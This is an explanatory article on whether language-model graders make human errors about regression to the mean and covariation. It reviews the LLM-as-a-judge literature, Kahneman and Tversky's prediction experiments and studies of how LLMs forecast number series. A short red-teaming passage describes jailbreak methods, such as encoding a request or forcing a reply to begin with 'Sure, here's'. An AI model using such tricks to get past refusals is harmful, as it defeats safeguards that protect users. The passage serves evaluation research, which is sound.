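# Do language-model graders repeat human errors about regression to the mean and covariation?

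## Language-model graders and the question about them

A language-model grader is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that scores or classifies the output of another system. Much of the literature calls this "LLM-as-a-judge". Developers use graders because human raters are slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, work badly on open-ended questions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of the practice, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the human raters agreed with one another.

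People who work with scores are prone to two statistical mistakes. The first is overlooking regression to the mean. Cases picked for an extreme first score tend to score closer to the average the second time, and people often credit the change to praise, punishment or a repair when chance is enough to explain it. The second is misjudging covariation, the degree to which one thing is more or less frequent when another is present. People see links between unrelated things and overstate weak ones. Language models now do a good share of the scoring that people used to do, and some of the interpretation, which raises the question of whether they make the same mistakes.

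### What a grader does

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes grading in simplified form. The developer combines the item with a context, usually a prompt with instructions and criteria, and the model generates an evaluation from both. The evaluation can be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence.

In the simplest format, the grader gives a single score. In one template from the survey, the grader rates a summary of a news article from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on each of four dimensions, so a summary might get a 4 for coherence and a 2 for relevance.

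A pairwise grader sees two answers to one question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, two models answered a question about how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. LLaMA-13B, a model without chat training, repeated itself, while Vicuna-13B, a chat model built on it, gave three worked examples. GPT-4 picked Vicuna's answer and described it as accurate. In that answer, however, mortgage rates rise when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, whereas such purchases normally lower them.

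The third format is a rubric verdict, in which the grader checks an answer against a list. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short answers to science questions against checklists of ten claims, with a yes or no for each. An answer with six yeses scores 6 out of 10.

Scoring answers separately and comparing them directly can produce different rankings. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *LLMs-as-Judges* that a grader may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then choose the second in a direct comparison.

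### Red-teaming and attack success rates

Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. With chatbots, this often means jailbreaking. The tester takes a request the system should refuse and disguises or rewords it, for instance by encoding it or by adding an instruction to begin the reply with "Sure, here's". A judge then decides from the reply whether the attack succeeded. The judge can be a person, a program that looks for certain phrases, or a language-model grader.

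The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish this share from what testers want to know, the probability of success under an ideal criterion, such as an expert ruling on whether the reply breaks a stated policy. The judge is only a substitute for that criterion, and often a poor one. A jailbreak that scores 0.65 is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 0.40, because the scores depend on what the judge counted and which attacks the testers sampled. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, similarly argues that changing the attack procedure or the scoring rule changes the measured harm rate even when the model stays the same.

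Developers and researchers use these scores to rank models and attack methods, and they use low scores to pick prompts for the next round of tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, describes two sets of tests. One is a benchmark built around cases in which existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. The other is a fixed set of jailbreak prompts generated by attacker models that were instructed to break earlier GPT models.

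Finally, grades help decide whether a fix worked. In October 2025 OpenAI reported on a change to ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations and measured it partly on examples "adversarially selected for high likelihood of eliciting undesired responses". The company warned that error rates on these examples do not represent ordinary traffic.

### True scores, noise and reliability

Running the same test twice usually gives slightly different results, because the tested model picks its words partly at random, a new sample of prompts would be a little easier or harder, and the grader may give a different verdict on a second reading. This variation is measurement noise. The true score of an item or system is the average it would get over endless repetitions of the same measurement, and each observed score is the true score plus noise.

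A "true" score can still be wrong, because repeating a test reduces noise but doesn't remove a grader's consistent leniency from the average. In Zhu's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, which raised the scores by about half a point out of ten. Chouldechova and colleagues treat noise as a problem of reliability and consistent error as a problem of validity.

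Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores. It runs from 0 to 1. If the true scores of a set of answers have a variance of 9 and noise adds a variance of 3, the observed variance is 12 and the reliability is 9/12, or 0.75. If the same grader then scores a set of answers that are nearly alike, with a true variance of 1, the noise variance is still 3, so the reliability falls to 1/4, or 0.25, even though the grader has not become any worse.

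Zhu shows how easily a reliability coefficient can mislead. A common one, which treats the items of a checklist as small repeated tests, was 0.5223 for the grader's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, which contain no grading error. In simulations that held the grader's error rate at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from about 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers differed from one another. A reliability figure therefore describes a grader together with a particular set of answers. Reliability matters for regression to the mean because it determines how far an extreme score will tend to move back toward the mean on a second measurement, a relation that Truman Kelley put into a formula.

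### Where a statistical error can enter

A grader that sees one answer at a time cannot commit the regression fallacy, which is to credit a movement towards the average to some cause. That mistake requires two scores and an explanation of the change between them. Misjudging covariation likewise requires a set of cases, some with the supposed cause and some without. A grader that sees a single answer can still be harsh, lenient or erratic, and its noise carries over into any later analysis, but it draws no conclusion about change or association. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (October 2026) supports the general point that a grader's background material matters as much as its skill. On a fact-checking collection where guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the best grader without the relevant material reached 0.587, while the worst grader with it reached 0.775.

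Errors can arise when a model draws a conclusion from many results. Developers can ask a language model to summarise a test run, explain why scores rose after an update, or identify which kinds of prompt go with failure. A case from Kaur shows how the last task can go wrong. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against both unsafe and safe models, its result cannot help to distinguish them. A reader needs both rates to see this, but an attack success rate gives only one of them.

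People and software can also make mistakes when they act on the scores. Suppose a team runs 1,000 prompts through a model that gives a harmful answer to each of them with a probability of 10%. About 100 prompts fail. The team changes something, retests those 100 and finds about 10 failures. The same drop would appear if the change had done nothing, because the team picked the prompts on one unlucky draw. Even if every grade is correct, someone comparing the two results could wrongly conclude that the change removed nine tenths of the problem. A script that approves any fix with a large enough drop would make the same mistake.

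OpenAI's practice is more careful than this, but selection still affects its comparisons. On its benchmark of difficult cases, OpenAI compares the new model with scores from the latest versions of the older models, instead of with their original failures. This removes much of the luck, but the cases still fit the older models' particular weaknesses, and OpenAI itself calls those models' lower refusal rates on the fixed jailbreak set expected. Its tests with attackers that adjust to each model's replies are better evidence of real improvement, and GPT-6 Astra also did better than its predecessors on those.

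Scoring an item and reading a set of results sometimes overlap. Some pipelines show the grader earlier scores, and *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that this makes the new score less independent. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most existing systems either treat a grader's output as the truth or correct it by rules of thumb, such as asking the grader several times.

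### Why models might repeat the errors, and why they might not

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and in that text people often misread improvement. They credit a coach's shouting when a player does better after a bad game, or a remedy when a cold goes away. Developers then train many models further on human preferences between answers. If human raters find a confident causal story more satisfying than "this is probably chance", the training will reward the story. Li and colleagues say in general terms that graders may inherit implicit biases from their training text.

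Some evidence that language models inherit human errors comes from studies of related errors. *CogBias* (2026) cites work that reported base-rate neglect in GPT-4. Base-rate neglect means ignoring how common something is in a group when judging a single case, and it is closely related to forecasting from an extreme score without considering the group average. However, *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reviews experiments in which models reproduced several human biases, sometimes with different strength, and warns against inferring that the underlying processes are the same.

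On the other hand, regression and covariation are textbook statistics. The correct account appears many times in a model's training data, and current models can do far harder mathematics than either topic requires. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives a score of 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems. A model also lacks a human coach's motive to believe that its own coaching worked.

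The main question is whether a model applies the statistics it can calculate when nobody has labelled the task as statistics. An old result from Zheng and colleagues gives reason for doubt. GPT-4 misgraded an elementary maths problem that it could solve when asked separately, because the wrong answers it was grading misled it. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials on maths questions, in 6 when prompted to reason step by step, and in 3 when given a reference solution. Later models with more training in reasoning did not necessarily grade better. Gu and colleagues found that four reasoning models agreed with human preferences in 56% to 62% of cases, compared with 62% for GPT-4-turbo. The two experiments show only that a model's skill at grading can differ from its skill at solving problems. Neither tested regression or covariation, and all of the models are well behind current ones.

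### What the catalogues of grader bias cover

Researchers have been listing the biases of graders since 2023, so a natural place to look for these two errors is in the lists.

| Catalogue | Effects listed |
|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | position, verbosity, self-enhancement; also weak grading of maths and reasoning |
| Ye and colleagues | position, verbosity, compassion-fade, bandwagon, distraction, fallacy-oversight, authority, sentiment, diversity, chain-of-thought, self-enhancement, refinement-aware |
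| Li and colleagues | position, verbosity, authority, bandwagon, compassion-fade, diversity, sentiment, token, context, overconfidence, self-enhancement, refinement-aware, distraction, fallacy-oversight |
| Gu and colleagues | diversity, cultural, self-enhancement, position, compassion-fade, style, length, concreteness |

A grader with position bias favours an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, and one with verbosity or length bias favours long answers. Self-enhancement is a grader's preference for its own output, and compassion-fade occurs when a grader changes its verdict after seeing the models' names. None of the four lists includes errors about regression to the mean or covariation.

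The testing method partly explains the gap. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) change one thing in a grader's prompt, such as adding a false citation to an answer, and check whether the verdict changes. This works well for detecting biases involving authority or length, but it cannot reveal a regression fallacy because the grader never sees two rounds of scores. *BiasScope* (2026) criticizes existing studies more broadly for mostly confirming biases researchers already knew about. An error's absence from the lists of biases is therefore not evidence that graders don't make it.

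Two of the listed effects could be confused with these human errors. A grader with length bias scores answers as if length and quality were more closely related than they are, which resembles an illusory correlation. But the tests never ask it to estimate an association from cases, and a simple preference for long answers would produce the same verdicts. Refinement-aware bias is a change in score when the grader is told that an answer is a revision. This resembles giving a fix undeserved credit, but there is no noisy first score from which the second could regress toward the mean.

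All four lists omit central tendency, the habit of avoiding the ends of a scale, which *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) notes in several studies of graders. It can be mistaken for a sensible allowance for chance. Suppose a set of answers averages 9 out of 10 and one of them gets a 7 on a noisy reading. An allowance for chance would raise the estimate towards 9, whereas central tendency would lower it towards the middle of the scale.

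## Regression to the mean and how people misread it

We can calculate how much change to expect from chance alone. Suppose a grader scores 270 answers whose true scores are 50, 60 or 70, with 90 answers at each level. Noise adds 10 points, subtracts 10 or does nothing, equally often. An answer can score 80 only if its true score is 70 and noise adds 10, which happens to 30 answers. When the grader scores those 30 again, 10 get 80, 10 get 70 and 10 get 60. Their average falls from 80 to 70, even though the answers and the grader are the same.

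The effect also appears when the rounds are compared in reverse order. Of the 30 answers that score 80 in the second round, 10 scored 80 in the first, 10 scored 70 and 10 scored 60, an average of 70. Chance explains both why the early leaders fell and why the later leaders started lower. An event between the rounds might seem to explain the fall, but it cannot explain the lower starting scores. The second round has as many 80s as the first, though mostly for different answers, so the scores as a whole do not move towards the middle.

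### Kelley's formula

The general rule follows from the definition of an observed score as a true score plus noise. If the noise averages zero and is unrelated to the true score, the variance of the observed scores is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the noise. The covariance of observed and true scores, a measure of how far they vary together, is simply the variance of the true scores. The best straight-line prediction of one quantity from another has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the predictor. Here that is the true-score variance divided by the observed variance, which is the reliability. A retest has the same true score and fresh noise that averages zero, so the same prediction serves for the retest. This gives Kelley's formula:

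expected retest score = mean + reliability × (observed score − mean)

If a test has a mean of 60 and a reliability of 0.6, someone who scores 90 has an expected retest score of 60 + 0.6 × 30, or 78. The best guess is that 12 of the 30 points above the mean were luck. Someone who scores 30 has an expected retest score of 42. Scores don't regress if the reliability is 1, and they regress all the way to the mean if it is 0. Lane's *Regression Toward the Mean* illustrates zero reliability with a simulation in which 25 people each predict 12 flips of a fair coin. One person got 10 right, but their expected score in another round is 6, the same as everyone else's.

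The 78 is an average over many such cases, and a single answer may well score 90 again. The mean must also be the mean of the group the answer comes from. If that group averages 95, we should expect an answer that scored 90 to score higher the next time.

The formula assumes that nothing has changed between the two measurements, so a difference between its prediction and the second score can indicate a real change. Suppose a large group of answers scored 90 and, after a change to the system, averages 70. Chance accounts for 12 of the 20 lost points, and something else must explain the other 8.

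### Heights and profits

Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who introduced the term "regression", found the effect in family heights. He compared grown children with the average of their two parents and estimated that the children deviated from the typical height by about two thirds as much as their parents. If the parents were three inches taller than average, the children were about two inches taller. Regression appears whenever two quantities are imperfectly correlated, as the heights of parents and children are. It does not require measurement error, which is small for height.

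Galton thought regression occurred because children inherit partly from more distant and more ordinary ancestors. The statistics professor Horace Secrist made a worse mistake in *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business* (1933), which tried to prove with a large collection of data that firms' profit rates converge on the average over time. The variability of profit rates had hardly changed. Secrist had selected firms with extreme profits, and their later profits regressed toward the mean. In his review of the book, Harold Hotelling compared this to lining up elephants to prove the multiplication table.

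### Predictions as extreme as the evidence

Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973) reports the classic experiments on how people handle regression to the mean. They proposed that people predict by representativeness, choosing the outcome that most resembles the evidence. A glowing description then leads people to forecast glowing results, even when the description is unreliable. Such a prediction is non-regressive, meaning it is as extreme as the evidence it rests on.

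To test this, they gave people descriptions of college freshmen, supposedly written by a counsellor after an interview. One group judged how each description compared with those of the student's classmates, and another predicted the student's class standing at the end of the year. The predictions should have stayed closer to the middle than the evaluations, since the counsellor could be wrong and much can happen in a year. But the predictions were almost as spread out. For five-adjective descriptions, the average standard deviation was 25.7 percentile points for evaluations and 24.0 for predictions. For longer reports, the figures were 22.2 and 21.4. Neither difference was statistically significant.

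In a second design, three groups predicted the grade point averages of ten hypothetical students, each from a single percentile score. All the groups saw the same ten scores, but the researchers told each group something different about what the scores measured.

| What the score measured | Participants | Rise in predicted grade per percentile point | Standard deviation of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
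| Rank in grade point average | 32 | 0.030 | 0.91 |
| Mental concentration, said to vary with sleep and mood | 37 | 0.029 | 0.87 |
| Sense of humour, said to predict grades without high accuracy | 35 | 0.022 | 0.69 |

People in the first group only had to convert a rank into a grade, so they had no reason to move their predictions toward the average. The second group should have done so, because the researchers had told them that the same person could get quite different scores on different days. But the two groups' predictions were almost identical. When one student ranked 40 percentile points above another, the first group predicted a grade 1.20 points higher and the second group predicted one 1.16 points higher. The humour group predicted a gap of 0.88, so they did allow for some regression, though Kahneman and Tversky considered it too little.

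People made overly extreme predictions even when they knew their evidence was weak. Officers on the Israeli Army's selection board predicted final grades at officer school for more than 200 candidates. They knew of research showing that such predictions correlated only 0.20 to 0.40 with the results. At that accuracy, their predictions should have varied less than half as much as the real grades. The predicted and real grades instead had virtually identical distributions, except that the officers predicted too few failures. In another experiment, the researchers told one group that predictions of a student's field from a short personality sketch were right about 55% of the time, and told a second group that they were right 27% of the time. The second group was less confident, with a mean estimate of 0.56 for its first choice, compared with 0.70 in the first group. But its predictions were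 no closer to how common the fields were.

People can even be more confident in predictions that deserve less confidence. Kahneman and Tversky report that people are surer when they predict outstanding success or utter failure than when they predict something mediocre, but regression is largest at those extremes.

Central tendency, the habit of giving ratings near the middle of a scale, can look like an allowance for chance. To avoid confusing the two, Kahneman and Tversky compared two judgments that central tendency would affect equally, such as an evaluation and a prediction.

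They also gave 108 graduate students in psychology a problem about a randomly chosen person who scores 140 on an IQ test. The problem said that the score is the sum of a true score and a random error, which is nearly the full model from which Kelley's formula follows. The students had to give an upper limit that they were 95% sure the true score was below, and a lower limit that they were 95% sure it was above. Because the average IQ is 100, the range between these limits should centre below 140, at 136 if the test's reliability is 0.9, for example. But 73 students centred their range on 140, 24 centred it lower and 11 centred it higher.

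### The flight instructors

The best-known example in the paper comes from one author's own experience. Instructors at a flight school had begun to praise every well-executed manoeuvre, on the advice of psychologists. They eventually objected that pilots praised highly for a difficult manoeuvre usually did worse on the next try. In a later account by the same authors, quoted by Decision Science News, the instructors concluded that praise harms learning and criticism helps it.

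How well a pilot flies a manoeuvre depends partly on luck, and skill improves slowly. A pilot who has just flown exceptionally well will therefore probably do worse next time, and one who has flown badly will probably do better, whatever the instructor says. Kahneman later recalled demonstrating this to the instructors by having each of them toss two coins at a target behind their back. Most of those who did best on the first toss did worse on the second, and most of those who did worst improved, without any praise or criticism.

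The instructors had observed a real change but attributed it to the wrong cause. This error, the regression fallacy, is a bad explanation given after the second result, whereas non-regressive prediction is a bad forecast made before it. The two often occur together, since someone who expects a top performance to be repeated will look for a reason when it isn't. But the instructors committed the fallacy while forecasting correctly, because they had learned to expect a decline after praise. A test of their forecasts alone would not have revealed the mistake.

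Kahneman and Tversky presented the instructors' claim to graduate students and asked how a psychologist should answer it. None mentioned regression. They suggested that praise might not work on pilots or that it made them overconfident, and some doubted that the instructors had seen a real decline. The students had almost certainly studied regression, but probably with fathers and sons as the example.

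According to Kahneman and Tversky, anyone who praises good work and criticises bad work can make the same mistake, because chance alone will make the criticism look effective and the praise look harmful. The story about the pilots is an anecdote, however, and the paper gives no data on them. Notz, Boschman and Bruning (2001), in *Punishment Without Cause*, tested the idea in a field experiment with leaders whose subordinates' performance was entirely random, so that neither reward nor punishment could have any effect. Leaders who believed their subordinates were capable punished them more and more over time but hardly changed how much they rewarded them. Leaders who believed their subordinates had little ability rewarded them less over time and punished them about as much as before, but this second pattern was not statistically significant. In both groups the balance moved towards punishment,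 as the theory predicts. Notz and colleagues nonetheless call the hypothesis only partially supported, because the leaders' behaviour also depended on what they thought of their subordinates.

A change can be partly regression to the mean and partly a real effect. British authorities put speed cameras at sites with unusually many accidents, and serious accidents there then fell. Statisticians have pointed out that the cameras saved lives, but some of the fall would have happened without them, so official claims overstated the benefit. Likewise, when developers retest the prompts that a model failed, any improvement may be partly regression and partly real.

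### Two beliefs that look similar

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that luck evens out, so that after a run of heads a coin is due to land tails. It leads to a different forecast from regression to the mean, though the two can sound alike. In the coin-guessing example, the person with 10 correct guesses should expect 6 next time. Someone who commits the gambler's fallacy would expect fewer than 6, believing that bad luck must offset the good. In the example of the answer that scored 90, the correct forecast is 78, because the 12 lucky points probably won't recur. Forecasting 66 would mean expecting 12 unlucky points to balance them.

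People who hold the opposite belief, in the "hot hand", think that a player who has just scored several times is more likely to score again. For the answer that scored 90, this belief could lead to a forecast of 90 or more, which is hard to tell from a non-regressive prediction. The reasoning is different, though, because the hot-hand belief should depend on whether the successes came in a recent streak, while people make non-regressive predictions even from a single test score or a counsellor's description. The hot-hand belief may also be correct in some settings, since a person's skill can vary from day to day.

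### Overreaction in a series

Kahneman and Tversky's participants made few predictions and never learned how they turned out. Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, gave people much better conditions. Their participants forecast a series of numbers with a known persistence, which is the share of a value's distance from the mean that carries over, on average, to the next value. At a persistence of 0, each value is independent of the last and the best forecast is always the mean. At 1, the series is a random walk, a series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step, and the best forecast is the latest value. In between, the best forecast is

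mean + persistence × (latest value − mean)

This is Kelley's formula with persistence in place of reliability.

An earlier version of the study, *Overreaction and Working Memory* (2020), describes the main experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 207 online participants to series with a persistence of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Each participant saw 40 past values and then made forecasts for 40 rounds, seeing a new value after each round. More accurate forecasts earned more pay. The researchers measured how strongly the forecasts followed the latest value and compared this "implied persistence" with the series' actual persistence.

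People adjusted to the series they saw, but not enough. When the real persistence was 1, their forecasts implied a persistence of about 1. According to Afrouzi and colleagues' 2021 draft, the implied persistence was 0.85 when the real figure was 0.6, and 0.45 when the real figure was 0. Suppose the latest value is 40 points above the mean. At a persistence of 0.6, the best forecast is 24 points above the mean, but participants' forecasts would typically be about 34 above. At a persistence of 0, where the error was largest, the latest value contains no information about the next one. The best forecast is then the mean, but participants' forecasts would typically be about 18 points above it.

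Participants made these errors despite having enough data to forecast well, since a standard statistical fit to the values they had already seen came close to the best possible forecasts. Technical knowledge did not help much. In a separate experiment with 204 MIT students of electrical engineering and computer science, the researchers told half of them what type of process generated the numbers, though not its persistence, and found no discernible effect on the errors.

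Why people overreact is less clear. Afrouzi and colleagues found that the overreaction grew in forecasts further ahead, whereas it should fade if people simply believed the series was more persistent than it is. They suggest that the latest value comes to mind most easily and distorts people's idea of the long-run mean, because recalling older values takes effort. Others are still testing rival explanations. The experiment in *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction* (Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo, 2025), for example, covers misjudged persistence and overconfidence in private information.

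Outside the laboratory, forecasters do not always overreact to news. Stock analysts underreacted when forecasting most firms' sales, although they leaned more towards overreaction where sales growth was less persistent. Every forecast in the laboratory experiment has an exact right answer, which makes the task easy to reuse, and researchers have since given it to language models.

### When people do allow for chance

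Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, argue that people have rough intuitive versions of statistical rules. People are more likely to use these rules when the role of chance is obvious, when it is clear what is being sampled and how, and when their culture treats statistical reasoning as the proper approach to the subject. Few people would credit a lucky run at dice to skill and expect it to continue. Luck is harder to see in a pilot's landing or a job interview, because each looks like a display of ability.

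Some of Kahneman and Tversky's own results fit this account. Their participants made regressive predictions when they predicted grades from a sense of humour, which people don't see as a measure of academic ability. When participants knew only that a student was in graduate school, their predictions of his field had a correlation of 0.74 with the popularity of the different fields, but they ignored popularity when they were given a personality sketch. The article *Regression to the Mean*, which reports four further experiments, states that systematic evidence on how, when and why people overlook the effect is lacking.

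Researchers disagree more about training. Kahneman and Tversky concluded from their graduate students' answers that statistical training alone does not change basic intuitions. Nisbett and colleagues hold that such training markedly improves everyday reasoning. The two positions are compatible if training mainly helps people who already recognise that a problem is statistical. The graduate students failed on the flight-school question, which gave no sign that it was about statistics. But most also failed on the IQ question, which explicitly mentioned random error, so failure to recognise a statistical problem cannot be the whole explanation.

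Small changes to the task can also help. Afrouzi and colleagues drew a red line at zero, the mean of the series, on the forecasting screen. In another condition, they made participants click on the value from ten rounds earlier before each new forecast. Both changes reduced the overreaction without teaching participants any statistics.

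## Whether language models allow for regression to the mean

Researchers have mostly tested whether a language model allows for chance by asking it to forecast a series of numbers, the task that Afrouzi and colleagues gave to people. The task tests for regression because the persistence of the series (ρ, or rho) corresponds to reliability in Kelley's formula. The lower ρ is, the closer the best forecast is to the mean. A forecaster who always repeats the latest value is right when ρ = 1 and makes a non-regressive prediction at any other value.

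These experiments are indirect evidence about graders, because the models saw numbers rather than answers to score. They had to judge from past values how long a deviation usually lasts, which is similar to judging how reliable an extreme score is.

### Forecasts from a chart

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave the forecasting task to six models from 2023 and 2024. They simulated 100 series at each of six values of ρ (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1) and drew each series as a chart. Each model saw the first 40 values and forecast the next two. It then saw one more value and forecast again, for five rounds in all.

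Bini and colleagues measured bias much as Afrouzi and colleagues had. They fitted a line relating each model's forecasts to the latest values and used its slope to calculate the model's "perceived persistence", which should equal the true ρ.

For forecasts one step ahead, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to the truth at every level of persistence (ρ). GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash perceived too much persistence, especially when true persistence was low. Afrouzi and colleagues found the same pattern in people.

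Bini and colleagues attribute the difference to size, since they class the three biased models as smaller versions of the other three. The GPT pair supports this only weakly. The paper lists no parameter count for GPT-4o, which made worse forecasts than GPT-4 despite scoring slightly higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (88.7 against 86.5).

The large models did worse when forecasting five steps ahead, where their perceived persistence was significantly too high, again mostly at low values of ρ. However, this measure exaggerates small errors. The effect of today's value shrinks by a factor of ρ at each step, so the correct slope after five steps is ρ⁵, and Bini and colleagues take the fifth root of the measured slope to calculate perceived persistence. If ρ is 0 and the measured slope is 0.01, the forecast is only 0.4 points too high when the latest value is 40 points above the mean.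 But the perceived persistence is about 0.40, which looks like a serious misreading of the series. The bias at five steps may therefore be real but change the forecasts by only a small number of points.

In another experiment, Bini and colleagues told the large models what kind of process produced the numbers and gave its formula, but not the value of ρ. This made the one-step forecasts more biased. Similar information had no discernible effect on Afrouzi and colleagues' student participants. Bini and colleagues suggest that extra information can overload a model, but did not test this.

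They also asked twelve models ten classic questions about beliefs, 100 times each. Three test whether the respondent ignores sample size and two test overconfidence. The others cover base-rate neglect, the conjunction fallacy (judging a detailed story more likely than one part of it), the gambler's fallacy, confirmation bias and anchoring. None of the ten concerns regression to the mean. Among the large models, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight, and Llama 3 70B to five.

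The base-rate question is the closest to regression to the mean, and it comes from the same 1973 paper by Kahneman and Tversky. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B answered it correctly every time. Claude 3 Opus never did, although only 10 of its 100 answers matched the usual human mistake. These questions have been in the literature for decades, so correct answers may come partly from memory. The simulated series are a better test because they were new to every model.

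### When random error looks like overreaction

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, repeated the forecasting experiment with Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model whose parameters anyone can download and modify. They gave it the past 40 values as numbers and asked how much the series would change over the next one and two steps.

They measured bias differently from Bini and colleagues. The model forecasts each value twice, first two steps ahead and then one step ahead. The revision is the later forecast minus the earlier one, and the error is the actual value minus the later forecast. A good forecaster's revisions do not predict its errors. If a forecaster overreacts to news, its upward revisions are too large, so the actual value tends to fall below the later forecast. A coefficient of −0.5 means that after an upward revision of 10 points, the actual value is on average 5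 points below the later forecast.

Qwen3-32B's coefficient was −0.456 at ρ = 0 and weakened steadily to −0.260 at ρ = 1. All six coefficients were statistically significant. Gao and colleagues conclude that the model overreacts to recent values and does so most when the series is least persistent, as people do.

But random error can also make the coefficient negative, because each forecast enters both the revision and the error. Suppose ρ is 1 and the latest value is 40, so the correct forecast is 40, but the model happens to forecast 55. The revision is then 15 points too high and the error is 15 points too low. Over many rounds, upward revisions will go with negative errors even if the model doesn't systematically overreact to the latest value. Gao and colleagues used a setting that removes almost all the randomness from the model's choice of words, but the problem remains because forecasts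 can still miss in unsystematic ways from one series to the next.

We can see how much this matters by comparing Qwen3-32B with two imaginary forecasters. One always repeats the latest value, which is a pure case of non-regressive prediction, and its coefficient is −(1 − ρ)/2. The other makes the correct forecast plus an unrelated random error. Its coefficient is

−a² / (a² + b² + 400ρ²)

where a and b are the standard deviations of the random errors one and two steps ahead, and 400 is the variance of the random steps in the series. At ρ = 0 the correct forecast is always the mean, so any spread in the forecasts is error. The spread of Qwen3-32B's forecasts there was 18.9 points one step ahead and 21.2 two steps ahead. Using these figures for a and b gives the last column.

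| ρ | Qwen3-32B | Always repeats the latest value | Correct forecast plus random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.456 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.40 | −0.43 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.30 | −0.41 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.20 | −0.38 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.10 | −0.34 |
| 1 | −0.260 | 0.00 | −0.30 |

The forecaster with random errors is closer to Qwen3-32B at every value of ρ, and its coefficient also weakens as ρ rises. The model's resemblance to the human pattern is therefore poor evidence that it overreacts. It may still overreact to the latest value, since a mixture of overreaction and random error could also fit the figures. Whatever the reason, its forecasts at ρ = 0 were certainly far too spread out. Bini and colleagues' measure separates the two explanations better, because random error does not change the slope of the line relating forecasts to the latest values.

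The wording of the task may also have encouraged chasing. Gao and colleagues asked for a change instead of a level, partly to imitate how people start from the last value on a graph. A model that cannot predict the next value and answers "no change" is repeating the latest value, whereas a model asked for a level might have given the mean.

### Retraining the model

Gao and colleagues then tried to correct the bias by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. They built about 30,000 examples from new simulated series, each pairing a history with the best possible forecast. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, usually less than 1% of the total. The training cost a few hundred dollars.

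On series that the model had not seen in training, the coefficients shrank to between −0.073 and −0.003, and none differed significantly from zero. The spread of the forecasts is more convincing evidence of improvement, because the coefficient is hard to interpret. At ρ = 0, where the best forecast is constant, the standard deviation of the one-step forecasts fell from 18.9 to 4.0. At ρ = 0.6, it fell from 24.9 to 14.8, compared with about 15 for the best possible forecasts. The original model's forecasts were as spread out as the series itself, much as the predictions of Kahneman and Tversky's participants were nearly as spread out as their evaluations.

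The forecasts two steps ahead improved less. At ρ = 0 they should all have been 0, but they averaged 6.0 with a standard deviation of 12.1. These remaining errors make the revisions larger without affecting the one-step errors, which pulls the coefficient towards zero and makes it look better.

The remedy also requires correct answers to train on. A formula can provide them for a simulated series, but a developer who wanted to train a model to discount extreme test scores would first need to know how reliable those scores were.

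### Stock returns

A model might do better with a kind of data often discussed in its training text than with artificial series. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on 1,283 contests from Forcerank, a website where people competed to rank ten stocks by their returns over the coming week. GPT-4o ranked the same stocks from their past twelve weekly returns, without the companies' names.

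Both the people and GPT-4o ranked recent winners too high. GPT-4o gave the latest week more than ten times as much weight as the week before, while the people gave it about three times as much. Recent winners actually tended to do slightly worse afterwards. The comparison with people is rough because, unlike GPT-4o, they knew which companies they were ranking and could read the news. But GPT-4o's error doesn't depend on that comparison, and it was not limited to stocks. When Chen and colleagues relabelled the same numbers as changes in companies' cash flows, the results were very similar.

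One of their experiments comes closer to testing for regression. They simulated series of twelve monthly market returns with a persistence between −0.9 and 0.9, and asked GPT-4o whether the market would rise, stay level or fall over the next six months. After an unusually good month, the right response is strong optimism at 0.9, no change of view at 0, and very slight pessimism at −0.9, where good and bad months tend to alternate. GPT-4o responded almost identically in all three cases. On a scale from −1 (fall) to 1 (rise), each extra percentage point of return in the latest month raised its forecast by 0.066 at a persistence of 0.9, 0.064 at 0 and 0.059 at −0.9.

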